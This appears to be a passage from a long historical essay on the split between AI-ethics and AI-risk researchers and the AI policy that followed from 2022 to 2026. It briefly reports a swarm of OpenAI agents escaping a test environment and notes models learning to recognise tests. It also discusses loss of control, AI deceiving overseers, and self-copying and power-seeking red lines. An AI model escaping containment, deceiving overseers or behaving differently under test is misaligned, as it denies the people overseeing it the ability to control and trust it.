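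Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, concede that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation. They report that concern about AI rises when people hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health.

The distraction argument returned in September 2026, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment, and it split the American left. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that offering people a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking them to ignore data centres and AI weapons. On the same day, Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, told readers of *The Nation* to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation. Three years earlier, the magazine had compared the threat of extinction to Saddam Hussein's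 mythical weapons.

The socialist magazine *Jacobin* published both views within a week. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, argued that the left was wrong to dismiss alarm about AI as "criti-hype", criticism that exaggerates a technology's power and so helps to sell it. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) focused on present harms and blamed exaggerated claims about AI for its use in war and health care before it was reliable enough.

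### Are the warnings advertising?

The charge of criti-hype belongs to a separate argument, about why executives issue warnings at all:

1. AI companies profit when customers and investors believe that their products are extremely powerful.
2. A warning that a product could end humanity implies that it is extremely powerful.
3. Therefore executives have a commercial reason to issue such warnings, true or not, and people should treat them as advertising.

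According to an article in Undark, "doomsaying is great marketing" because a business that hears how powerful AI is will fear being left behind without it. *The psychology of AI doom*, from Andrew Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the same point about investors, who will assume a technology that can destroy the world must be worth a lot.

The argument revived in autumn 2026, when warnings from AI companies' own staff dominated the news. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* complained that an AI industry behaving "uncannily and bizarrely" had inundated the public. The same writer followed up that week with *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*. In November, Duran (2026) asked Gebru in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

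The fullest version is *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 article by the science writer Philip Ball in the British magazine *Prospect*. Ball calls extinction "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". He complains that journalists assume the people who make the technology know best, and argues that making it gives them no special knowledge of society. He thinks the industry's leaders have come to believe their own myth, so his argument doesn't require them to be plotting. He also concedes that the warnings are old, citing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

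A week later, Alexander (2026) built a reply around that concession. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* argues that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. The record supports this. I. J. Good and Yudkowsky wrote about the danger long before OpenAI existed. Months before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman made the remark about the threat to humanity that Senator Blumenthal later quoted to him. The industry therefore did not invent these warnings, though it may have greatly amplified them.

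Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, but few respondents stood to profit from selling chatbots. If warnings of extinction helped sell AI products, all the companies should have used them, but Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 extinction statement, and its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, was publicly sceptical of such predictions.

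The advertising argument is still a good reason to give little weight to Altman's word alone. It doesn't apply to Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google before he began warning the public, and it has no bearing on whether the danger exists.

### Do the warnings help large companies shape regulation?

Alexander considers a third suspicion the most popular. Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

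1. Politicians who fear extinction will ask for advice from the companies that build the most advanced systems.
2. Those companies will recommend rules that suit them, such as licences that small rivals can't afford, or controls on future systems that leave today's products alone.
3. Therefore extinction warnings lead to laws that protect large companies from competitors and from responsibility for present harms.

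The licences that Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023 fit this well, since they would not have applied to most of what OpenAI was already selling. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, contrasts the AI companies with the cigarette makers who met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953. The tobacco executives decided to spread doubt about an existing harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies, he argues, fill the debate with talk of harms that might exist one day.

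People who make the capture argument disagree about what the companies want. *The psychology of AI doom* accuses them of seeking heavy regulation to burden competitors and developers who share their models openly. Kayser-Bril, who works for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, accuses them of avoiding regulation. A single law could do both only if it were strict about something that small rivals do and lenient about what large companies do. Altman's proposed licence does not obviously meet that condition, because a small company would have needed one only if it built one of the most capable models.

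Swoboda and colleagues add that industries under threat of regulation usually play down their dangers, as tobacco and energy companies did. Frightening lawmakers is a risky way to escape strict laws. The toughest proposals of 2023, FLI's pause and Yudkowsky's ban, did not come from the companies. Whether a particular law amounts to regulatory capture depends much more on who drafted it and who has to obey it than on whether its supporters talked about extinction.

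### Are ethics proposals too general?

AI-risk researchers have their own complaints. Bristow and colleagues report that many feel they get insults instead of arguments, and that some compare working only on algorithmic bias to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe a more practical objection, which they call the scoping argument. The objection is that an engineer who hears that a system should be "just" or "inclusive" does not know what to change in the model.

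The objection is fair to many of the 84 sets of principles that Anna Jobin and colleagues collected, but not to the field's best technical work, such as "Gender Shades", which gave companies an error rate that their engineers could reduce. Other proposals were not meant for engineers. San Francisco's police could obey a ban on face recognition without a better algorithm, and a company can raise its data workers' pay without changing the model. AI-risk researchers are also in a weak position to make this objection, since nobody can yet write "human values" into a program either.

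### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller also measured how far apart the two communities are. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research. They then used a language model to discard papers that were not really about either subject. Of the remaining 6,442 papers, 45 percent contained only safety terms, 46 percent only ethics terms and under 10 percent both.

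They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. They measured homophily, the tendency to associate with people like oneself, as the share of links that join members of the same group, which was 83.1 percent. By their figures, about 47 percent of links join two safety researchers, 36 percent join two ethics researchers and 17 percent cross between the groups. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to group, about 49 percent would have crossed.

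The co-authorship links between the two fields depend on a few people. The 1 percent of authors with the most co-authors lie on 58 percent of the shortest chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. Roytburg and Miller call the connection fragile, but the figure was still 53 percent when they randomly shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the same authors. This weakens their point, because a few very well-connected people hold most scientific networks together, whether or not the researchers are in dispute. Ethics researchers are not close to one another either. Chains of five links or fewer connect 15 percent of pairs within ethics and 17 percent of pairs across the two fields.

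Sorting by keyword also misclassifies papers. In a trial on 225 papers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the safety terms matched 91 percent of the safety papers but also 41 percent of the papers that did not belong. The ethics terms matched 80 percent of the ethics papers and 56 percent of those that did not belong. The language model removed most of the irrelevant papers, and its decisions agreed with human ones more than 90 percent of the time. But the label on each remaining paper still came from the keywords. "Explainability" and "testing" both counted as safety terms, so a study that tested a hiring model for bias could be counted as half safety research.

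By this method 51 percent of the authors in the network were mixed, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that 83.1 percent of collaboration took place within two separate groups. The figures are consistent only if the calculation put the mixed authors in one group or the other, or left them out. Many of the "safety" papers also concern matters such as resistance to hacking, and their authors may never have thought about extinction. The study left out forums and unpublished papers, where much AI-risk work appears. It provides good evidence that people who use the two vocabularies seldom write together, but weaker evidence about the dispute over extinction.

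### Attempts at common ground

Some researchers have argued that the two sets of concerns are connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a society divided by AI-made propaganda may handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. On this view, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to work on misinformation.

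Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, questioned whether safety research is mainly about extinction. They reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, such as a blurred image that a classifier gets wrong. They worry that tying safety to extinction drives away researchers with other concerns, misleads the public about the field, and creates opposition to safety measures among people who find the predictions implausible. Their search terms included "robust", and they excluded the forums where AI-risk researchers talk to each other, so the review was likely to find mostly ordinary engineering. The review still shows that much safety work doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence.

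Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then compared the two fields directly. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) distinguishes four ways of dealing with the tension. People can try to discredit the other side, ignore it, share a conference with it while talking past each other, or look for problems that both need to solve. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour the last, which they call critical bridging. They searched 3,550 papers for shared problems and found that researchers in both fields worry about unreliable benchmarks, systems that nobody can interpret, undisclosed training data, misuse and weak governance.

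Both communities want AI systems to be explainable, but for different reasons. Ethics researchers want someone refused a bank loan to be able to contest the decision, while safety researchers want engineers to be able to catch a dangerous system before it acts. An explanation that helps an engineer may be useless to the loan applicant. The two communities' methods also differ, since ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects and safety researchers almost never do.

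Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of the two fields has grown more similar, mostly because safety papers have come to read more like ethics papers. They warn that AI writing tools, which make all scientific prose sound alike, may account for some of the recent change. Only one of them labelled the papers, using titles and abstracts. They did not study money, which they suspect drives much of the hostility.

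Not everyone wants to bring the two communities together. Bristow and colleagues mention critics who reject the idea that both sides have something valuable to offer, and others who would cooperate if AI-risk researchers first admitted that talk of extinction benefits technology companies. The main organisation for those who do want to unite the communities is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025 with Stuart Russell as its president. Roytburg and Miller praise it as a first act of unification, but note that its call for papers still tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

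## 2022–2024: How the concerns entered government policy

In October 2022 the White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which drew on a decade of AI-ethics research. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order requiring companies to report on models that might deceive the people overseeing them, a danger AI-risk researchers had described. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covered both sets of concerns. By then Britain and the United States had also opened AI safety institutes to test advanced models.

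### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* on 4 October 2022, eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT. It sets out five principles for automated systems that affect people's rights or their access to important services. Under these principles, the systems should be safe and effective, avoid discrimination and protect privacy. People should know when a system is making decisions about them and be able to turn to a human instead.

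Several of the people who worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights came from AI-ethics research. Alondra Nelson, who led the work, was a sociologist of science and race. Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, both computer scientists, had worked together on the ranking method that Friedler presented in Montreal in 2014. Rashida Richardson, a lawyer, had directed policy research at AI Now.

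Their field's findings are easy to recognise in the Blueprint. EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022) quotes the Blueprint's call for representative data, which "Gender Shades" had shown to be lacking. It also quotes the call for protection against "proxies for demographic features", such as the postcodes that Italian computer scientists had warned about in 2008. The Blueprint also describes a hiring tool that marked down applications containing the word "women's", as Amazon's reportedly did. It does not discuss superintelligence or human extinction.

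The Blueprint was non-binding and, by its own terms, not government policy. It gained some force in March 2024, when the White House budget office told federal agencies to check systems that affect people's rights for discrimination, and to stop using any that did not meet the office's minimum standards by December. The next administration replaced those instructions.

### The uses Europe banned or restricted

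The European Union went further and wrote a law. In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed an AI Act that sorted uses of AI by risk. The Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work or school, and the indiscriminate collection of photographs from the internet to build face-recognition databases. The police may not use live face recognition in public places except in certain cases, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in a serious crime. These exceptions make the ban looser than the one San Francisco passed in 2019.

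The Act bans some practices and regulates a longer list of "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan. Developers of these systems must check their training data for bias, keep records and ensure that a person can oversee the system. The Act bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based only on profiling or personality traits. A program like COMPAS, which also used a defendant's criminal record, would more likely count as high-risk, because that list includes tools for assessing the risk of reoffending.

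One provision of the EU AI Act follows directly from fairness research. European privacy law makes it hard for companies to process data about ethnicity or health, but developers need data about ethnicity to tell whether a system treats ethnic groups differently. The Act therefore lets developers of high-risk systems use such data, under safeguards, to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendments extended this permission, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

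### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into risk categories by use. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) point out in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that a model with many uses does not fit any one category. The Commission's draft did not cover these models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), Slovenia, which chaired the Council of member states in late 2021, first added an article on "general purpose AI systems". The article mostly exempted them, and FLI lobbied to reverse the exemption. In late 2022 the Council proposed applying some of the high-risk rules to these systems, but left the difficult details to the Commission.

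After ChatGPT's release, both communities called for more regulation. In April 2023, weeks after rejecting FLI's pause letter, Timnit Gebru joined researchers from the AI Now Institute and elsewhere in a brief to European lawmakers. They argued that a model's original developer must be responsible for flaws that arose in training, because companies that build on the model cannot fix them, and that the developer should not be able to avoid this responsibility with a legal disclaimer. The same month, twelve members of the European Parliament called for rules on powerful general-purpose AI (SiliconANGLE, *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI*, 2023).

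FLI wanted nearly the same thing. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) also placed most of the responsibility on the original developers, and cited discrimination as well as chemical weapons and "technical alignment failures". It called for mandatory outside assessment and a new European AI Office. People who were arguing in the press about extinction therefore supported similar rules in Brussels.

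The companies lobbied on the other side. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Byte by byte* (2023) that senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with industry and 12 with civil society. Microsoft asked for rules based on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", which would have put the burden on its customers. Meta sent governments a 134-page table of proposed changes.

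In November, Germany, France and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation (general-purpose) models and proposed that developers regulate themselves, Fortune (2023) reported. Verfassungsblog (2023) attributes their position to pressure from Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, wrote that Parliament's proposal would effectively ban European language models.

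The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December 2023, after 36 hours of talks, and Parliament approved the Act the following March by 523 votes to 46. All developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data. Bender and Gebru had wanted developers to document their data, though copyright holders also pressed for this. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

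Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) complained that lobbying had left general-purpose AI largely exempt from the EU AI Act. That was a fair description of the lighter tier of rules for these models, but less so of the upper tier, which nobody had proposed in 2021. The Future of Life Institute had asked for an AI Office and compulsory outside assessment. It got the office, inside the European Commission, but not the assessment requirement. The Act's preamble lists possible systemic risks, including both models that copy themselves or escape human control and models that discriminate.

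A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. Under its safety chapter, every signatory with such a model must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Discrimination is not one of the four, so in practice the AI-risk community had more influence on this part of the law.

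### Where the Act stands in late 2026

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that the law has come into effect unevenly. Eight bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who neglect those duties. The ninth ban, on tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

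The high-risk rules, which cover hiring, credit and most of the other harms AI-ethics researchers had documented, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the law to 8 July 2026 and its publication to 24 July, nine days before the old deadline.

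The delay came partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies would use to show compliance. These were originally due in April 2025, but the first appeared in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and the changes "more cosmetic than real", because the postponed rules remain much as they were. People who wanted the rules object instead that a job applicant rejected by a biased program will wait at least 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

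### Counting computation

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 used the same kind of threshold, set ten times higher. FLI's pause letter had also relied on training computation to compare systems. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do. A common approximation is:

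training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations to make a prediction and four to correct the error. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

| | EU AI Act | US executive order |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations |
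| Compared with GPT-3 | 32 times as many | 317 times as many |
| GPT-4, by outside estimates about 2 × 10^25 | above | below |
| Main duty above the threshold | test the model and reduce its risks | report training plans and test results |

Like the licences Sam Altman had proposed to the Senate, the American threshold therefore probably covered none of the models then on sale. Training computation is also only a rough guide to danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of training, and a model may do better if it spends longer on each answer, which the threshold doesn't count. The European law partly allows for this by letting the Commission also designate models below the threshold.

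Biden required the reports under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents power over industry. His order gave three examples of the dangers: helping with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The third is close to Nick Bostrom's treacherous turn. In a section on civil rights, Biden told agencies to address discrimination by algorithms in housing, public benefits and the courts. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

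### The companies' promises

On 21 July 2023, three months before the order, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have outsiders test their models before release, guard the models against theft, and research bias and privacy. They also promised to develop watermarks for AI-generated media, one of the few proposals in FLI's letter that Gebru and Bender had supported. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than those already available.

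In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues reported how 16 companies that had made these commitments scored on them, based on the public record. The companies averaged about half the possible points overall, and only 17 percent for protecting models against theft. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, but outsiders then have little reason to rely on commitments they cannot check.

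AI-risk researchers wanted commitments that would apply before a dangerous model existed. The team at Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center that later became METR developed the idea that a company should name a dangerous ability in advance and say what it will do if a model acquires it. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. For example, if tests showed that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to hold it back until it was much better protected against theft and misuse. OpenAI published a similar framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

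This partly answers Andrew Ng's old objection to early safety work, because a company can agree on what would show that the danger has arrived without agreeing on when it will come. The weakness is that the company writes the policy, runs most of the tests and can change the rules when they become expensive.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Britain moved unusually fast, promising £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April 2023, five weeks before the extinction statement. The taskforce's chairman was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, who had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* on the need to slow the race to "God-like AI". Bengio and Christiano became advisers. David Krueger, who had initiated the extinction statement, joined as a research director.

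On 1 and 2 November 2023, Rishi Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China, the EU and 26 other countries signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They attributed part of the danger to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a problem that in 2014 had been discussed mostly at a few institutes and on an internet forum. The EU's negotiators copied the phrase almost word for word into the preamble of the AI Act.

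The declaration also mentions fairness, privacy and bias, but more briefly. Over 100 trade unions, rights groups and individuals told Sunak in a letter that the summit had shut out the people AI affected most. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, took up their argument in a speech in London on the summit's first day. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his health-care plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

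At the summit Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own. They were very different in size:

- The British institute inherited the £100 million. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff, among them Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind.
- The American institute belonged to NIST, the standards agency that had tested face recognition in 2019. For its first year Congress gave it $10 million, less than a tenth of the British sum. Christiano became its head of AI safety in April 2024.

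Before Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported, citing unnamed sources, that some NIST employees had threatened to resign because they feared his links to effective altruism would damage the agency's reputation for objectivity. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to new models before release. Neither institute could stop a release. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

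### Seoul and the International AI Safety Report

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the companies' safety frameworks became an international commitment. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish a framework by the following summit, in February 2025. Each would state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Several companies, including Mistral, missed the deadline, and the commitment had no penalties. But within two years of a small AI-risk laboratory proposing the idea, the EU's Code of Practice, which companies use to comply with European law, required a similar framework from its signatories.

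The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report, loosely modelled on the assessments that inform climate negotiations. They asked Bengio to lead it, and Britain's institute provided the staff. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025. Ninety-six experts contributed to the full report, and thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The writers had to describe disagreements among scientists and could not recommend policies.

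The second edition, in February 2026, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, this would require a system that can undermine control, tends to use that ability, and is in a setting that gives it the opportunity. The contributors judged that existing systems were not capable enough but were improving at relevant skills, such as working for long periods without help. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, so a good test result was weaker evidence than before. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control was. Some considered it implausible, while others thought it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm could be so great.

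The first edition had separate sections on bias, privacy and the environment. The second dropped those sections to concentrate on "emerging risks", though it kept one on jobs. The United States backed the first edition but not the second.

### China and the scientists' dialogues

China had binding rules for chatbots before the EU did. Its measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and dealt mainly with content, though they also prohibited discrimination. Under a draft standard from October, companies would have had to take 4,000 samples from each collection of training data and reject the whole collection if more than 5 percent contained "illegal and negative information". Safety in this sense included protecting the government from criticism. Matsakis (2023) notes in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that the draft also advised companies not to make their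 censorship too obvious.

Some Chinese scientists shared the Western fear of losing control of AI. In October 2023, Bengio, Stuart Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety in England. At the second, in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out serious cyberattacks.

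Six months later, a Chinese standards committee warned in a governance framework that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. This warning closely resembles the red lines and the older idea of instrumental convergence, but that does not prove that the dialogues caused it. The framework was voluntary, and China had stayed out of the government testing plan that ten countries and the EU agreed to on the second day at Bletchley. The clearest agreement between the United States and China was narrow. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

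### Advisers, think tanks and staff

Both communities influenced policy mostly by supplying people. The people who wrote the Blueprint had already published the research it drew on. In 2021 Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now became advisers to the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law. On the AI-risk side, Christiano and Krueger went into government, and Bengio advised on several of the most important texts. Few officials understood large models in 2023, so people who could explain them were likely to be asked to draft policy.

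The AI-risk community had much more money for this. Open Philanthropy had spent over $330 million on preventing harm from advanced AI by October 2023, according to Matsakis. Several new think tanks opened in Washington that year, most of them linked to effective altruism, and the Center for AI Safety registered its first lobbyist. Open Philanthropy also funded the RAND Corporation, a large, older research institute. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes RAND's head, Jason Matheny, who told staff in October 2023 that RAND's work had informed new controls on chip exports and "a key executive action" due the following week, when Biden signed his order.

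### The dispute over the Horizon fellows

That same month Politico published an investigation of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge and pays them to work in government for a year or two. A 1970 law allows non-profits to pay such salaries. Open Philanthropy had started the programme and supported its first class with almost $3 million.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises Politico's findings. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was relying on three senators for AI legislation, and each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had questioned Altman in May and then proposed licences for AI developers. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

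Critics inferred that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards distant risks and away from rules that would restrict technology companies now. They also said that Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, which might gain from licences. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Washington Examiner that having such people work on AI law "is a conflict of interest".

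Horizon replied that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not select fellows by their opinions. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had run it independently of Open Philanthropy from the start. He added that the host offices decided what fellows worked on, that Horizon turned down donors who wanted particular policies, and that former employees of AI companies were sometimes those companies' sharpest critics. One fellow was checking AI tools for fairness, and another had helped run a programme that sent out free Covid tests.

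The funding and the placements are undisputed, but their effect on policy is much less clear. Blumenthal's licensing proposal resembled what Altman had proposed to him in public, so he did not need a fellow to suggest it, and it never became law. Biden's order, which RAND said it had influenced, included a separate section on civil rights. Still, a funder can influence an office without giving instructions, by choosing which kind of expertise the office receives free of charge, and no comparable programme offered senators dozens of researchers on algorithmic discrimination.

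Horizon has continued to grow. The Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and reported that Dustin Moskovitz's foundation had given Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors, considers it a success that every fellow who completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. The Washington Examiner treats the same pattern as a sign that the funders' influence lasts.

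## 2023–2024: Conflicts between researchers and their employers

Between September 2022 and May 2024, Meta, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenAI each closed a team that studied how the company's technology could do harm. The first three teams worked on AI ethics or responsible design, and OpenAI's worked on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI's board had the legal power to put the company's mission before profit. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, and four days later it agreed to take him back.

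### Cuts to ethics teams

In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, about two dozen engineers, ethicists and others who advised on the possible harms of new products. Meta told the *Wall Street Journal* that most of them would do similar work elsewhere in the company, though it did not guarantee them jobs.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and laid off about half its staff a week later, including all but one member of its machine-learning ethics team. Musk said he had no choice because the company was losing over $4 million a day. The team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, had been unusually open about Twitter's faults. In 2021 it published a test showing that the program Twitter used to crop photographs for previews favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter stopped using the program for most pictures.

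The best-documented case is Microsoft's ethics and society team, which had about 30 members in 2020. The team turned the company's general principles into rules that product designers could follow. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a reorganisation in October 2022 cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice-president, told them in a recorded meeting that the pressure from Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he declined, but said the team was "evolving" and would not go away. Microsoft closed the team on 6 March 2023, during a round of 10,000 layoffs.

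Microsoft said it had increased the number of people responsible for AI principles in its product teams and its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules. A specialist inside a product team can learn of a design early enough to change it, but also works for the manager who has to ship the product. The ethics team had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could imitate a named artist almost perfectly, and had proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking those names. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns raised in the memo.

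Meta broke up a second team, Responsible AI, in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. The company said it would keep investing in safe and responsible development. The news came out on 18 November, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman.

### The board's legal power

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) explains how OpenAI's non-profit controlled its business. The non-profit owned a small company that, as general partner, had the right to run the for-profit partnership. The same company managed the subsidiary in which Microsoft had invested. Microsoft owned 49 percent of that subsidiary but had no seat on the board. OpenAI had warned investors that the business might never make a profit and that they should view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

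OpenAI's directors owed their legal duty to the charity's purpose, so they could dismiss a successful chief executive if they thought he endangered it. Three directors had left during 2023, leaving six. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman ran the company. The other four, who together had a majority, were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

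### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman. In a public statement, OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the board to do its job. It gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned from the company.

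On Saturday investors and executives pressed for Altman's return, and the directors discussed it with him. On Sunday he came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati wanted to rehire him, but the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join them.

On Monday employees published a letter telling the directors that they "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. By the end of the day 747 of about 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). One of them was Sutskever, who had helped organise Altman's dismissal and now said he deeply regretted it. Some investors were considering legal action.

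Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive, without a board seat for the time being. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. Microsoft later received a non-voting observer seat.

During the crisis, the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever confirmed this under oath in 2026 and said he had not been "excited" about the idea.

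### What the board meant by "candid"

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal, and the firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Many people had assumed that the cause was a danger in some new model. The firm found that the directors had acted within their powers, but had moved quickly and without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and Altman then rejoined the board.

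More evidence came out in May 2026, when Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business went to trial. Sutskever testified that he had spent at least a year considering whether to remove Altman and had written a document for the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The document was 52 pages long, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Sutskever ran a competing company by then, but he also held about $7 billion of OpenAI's shares, so he had good reason not to damage OpenAI.

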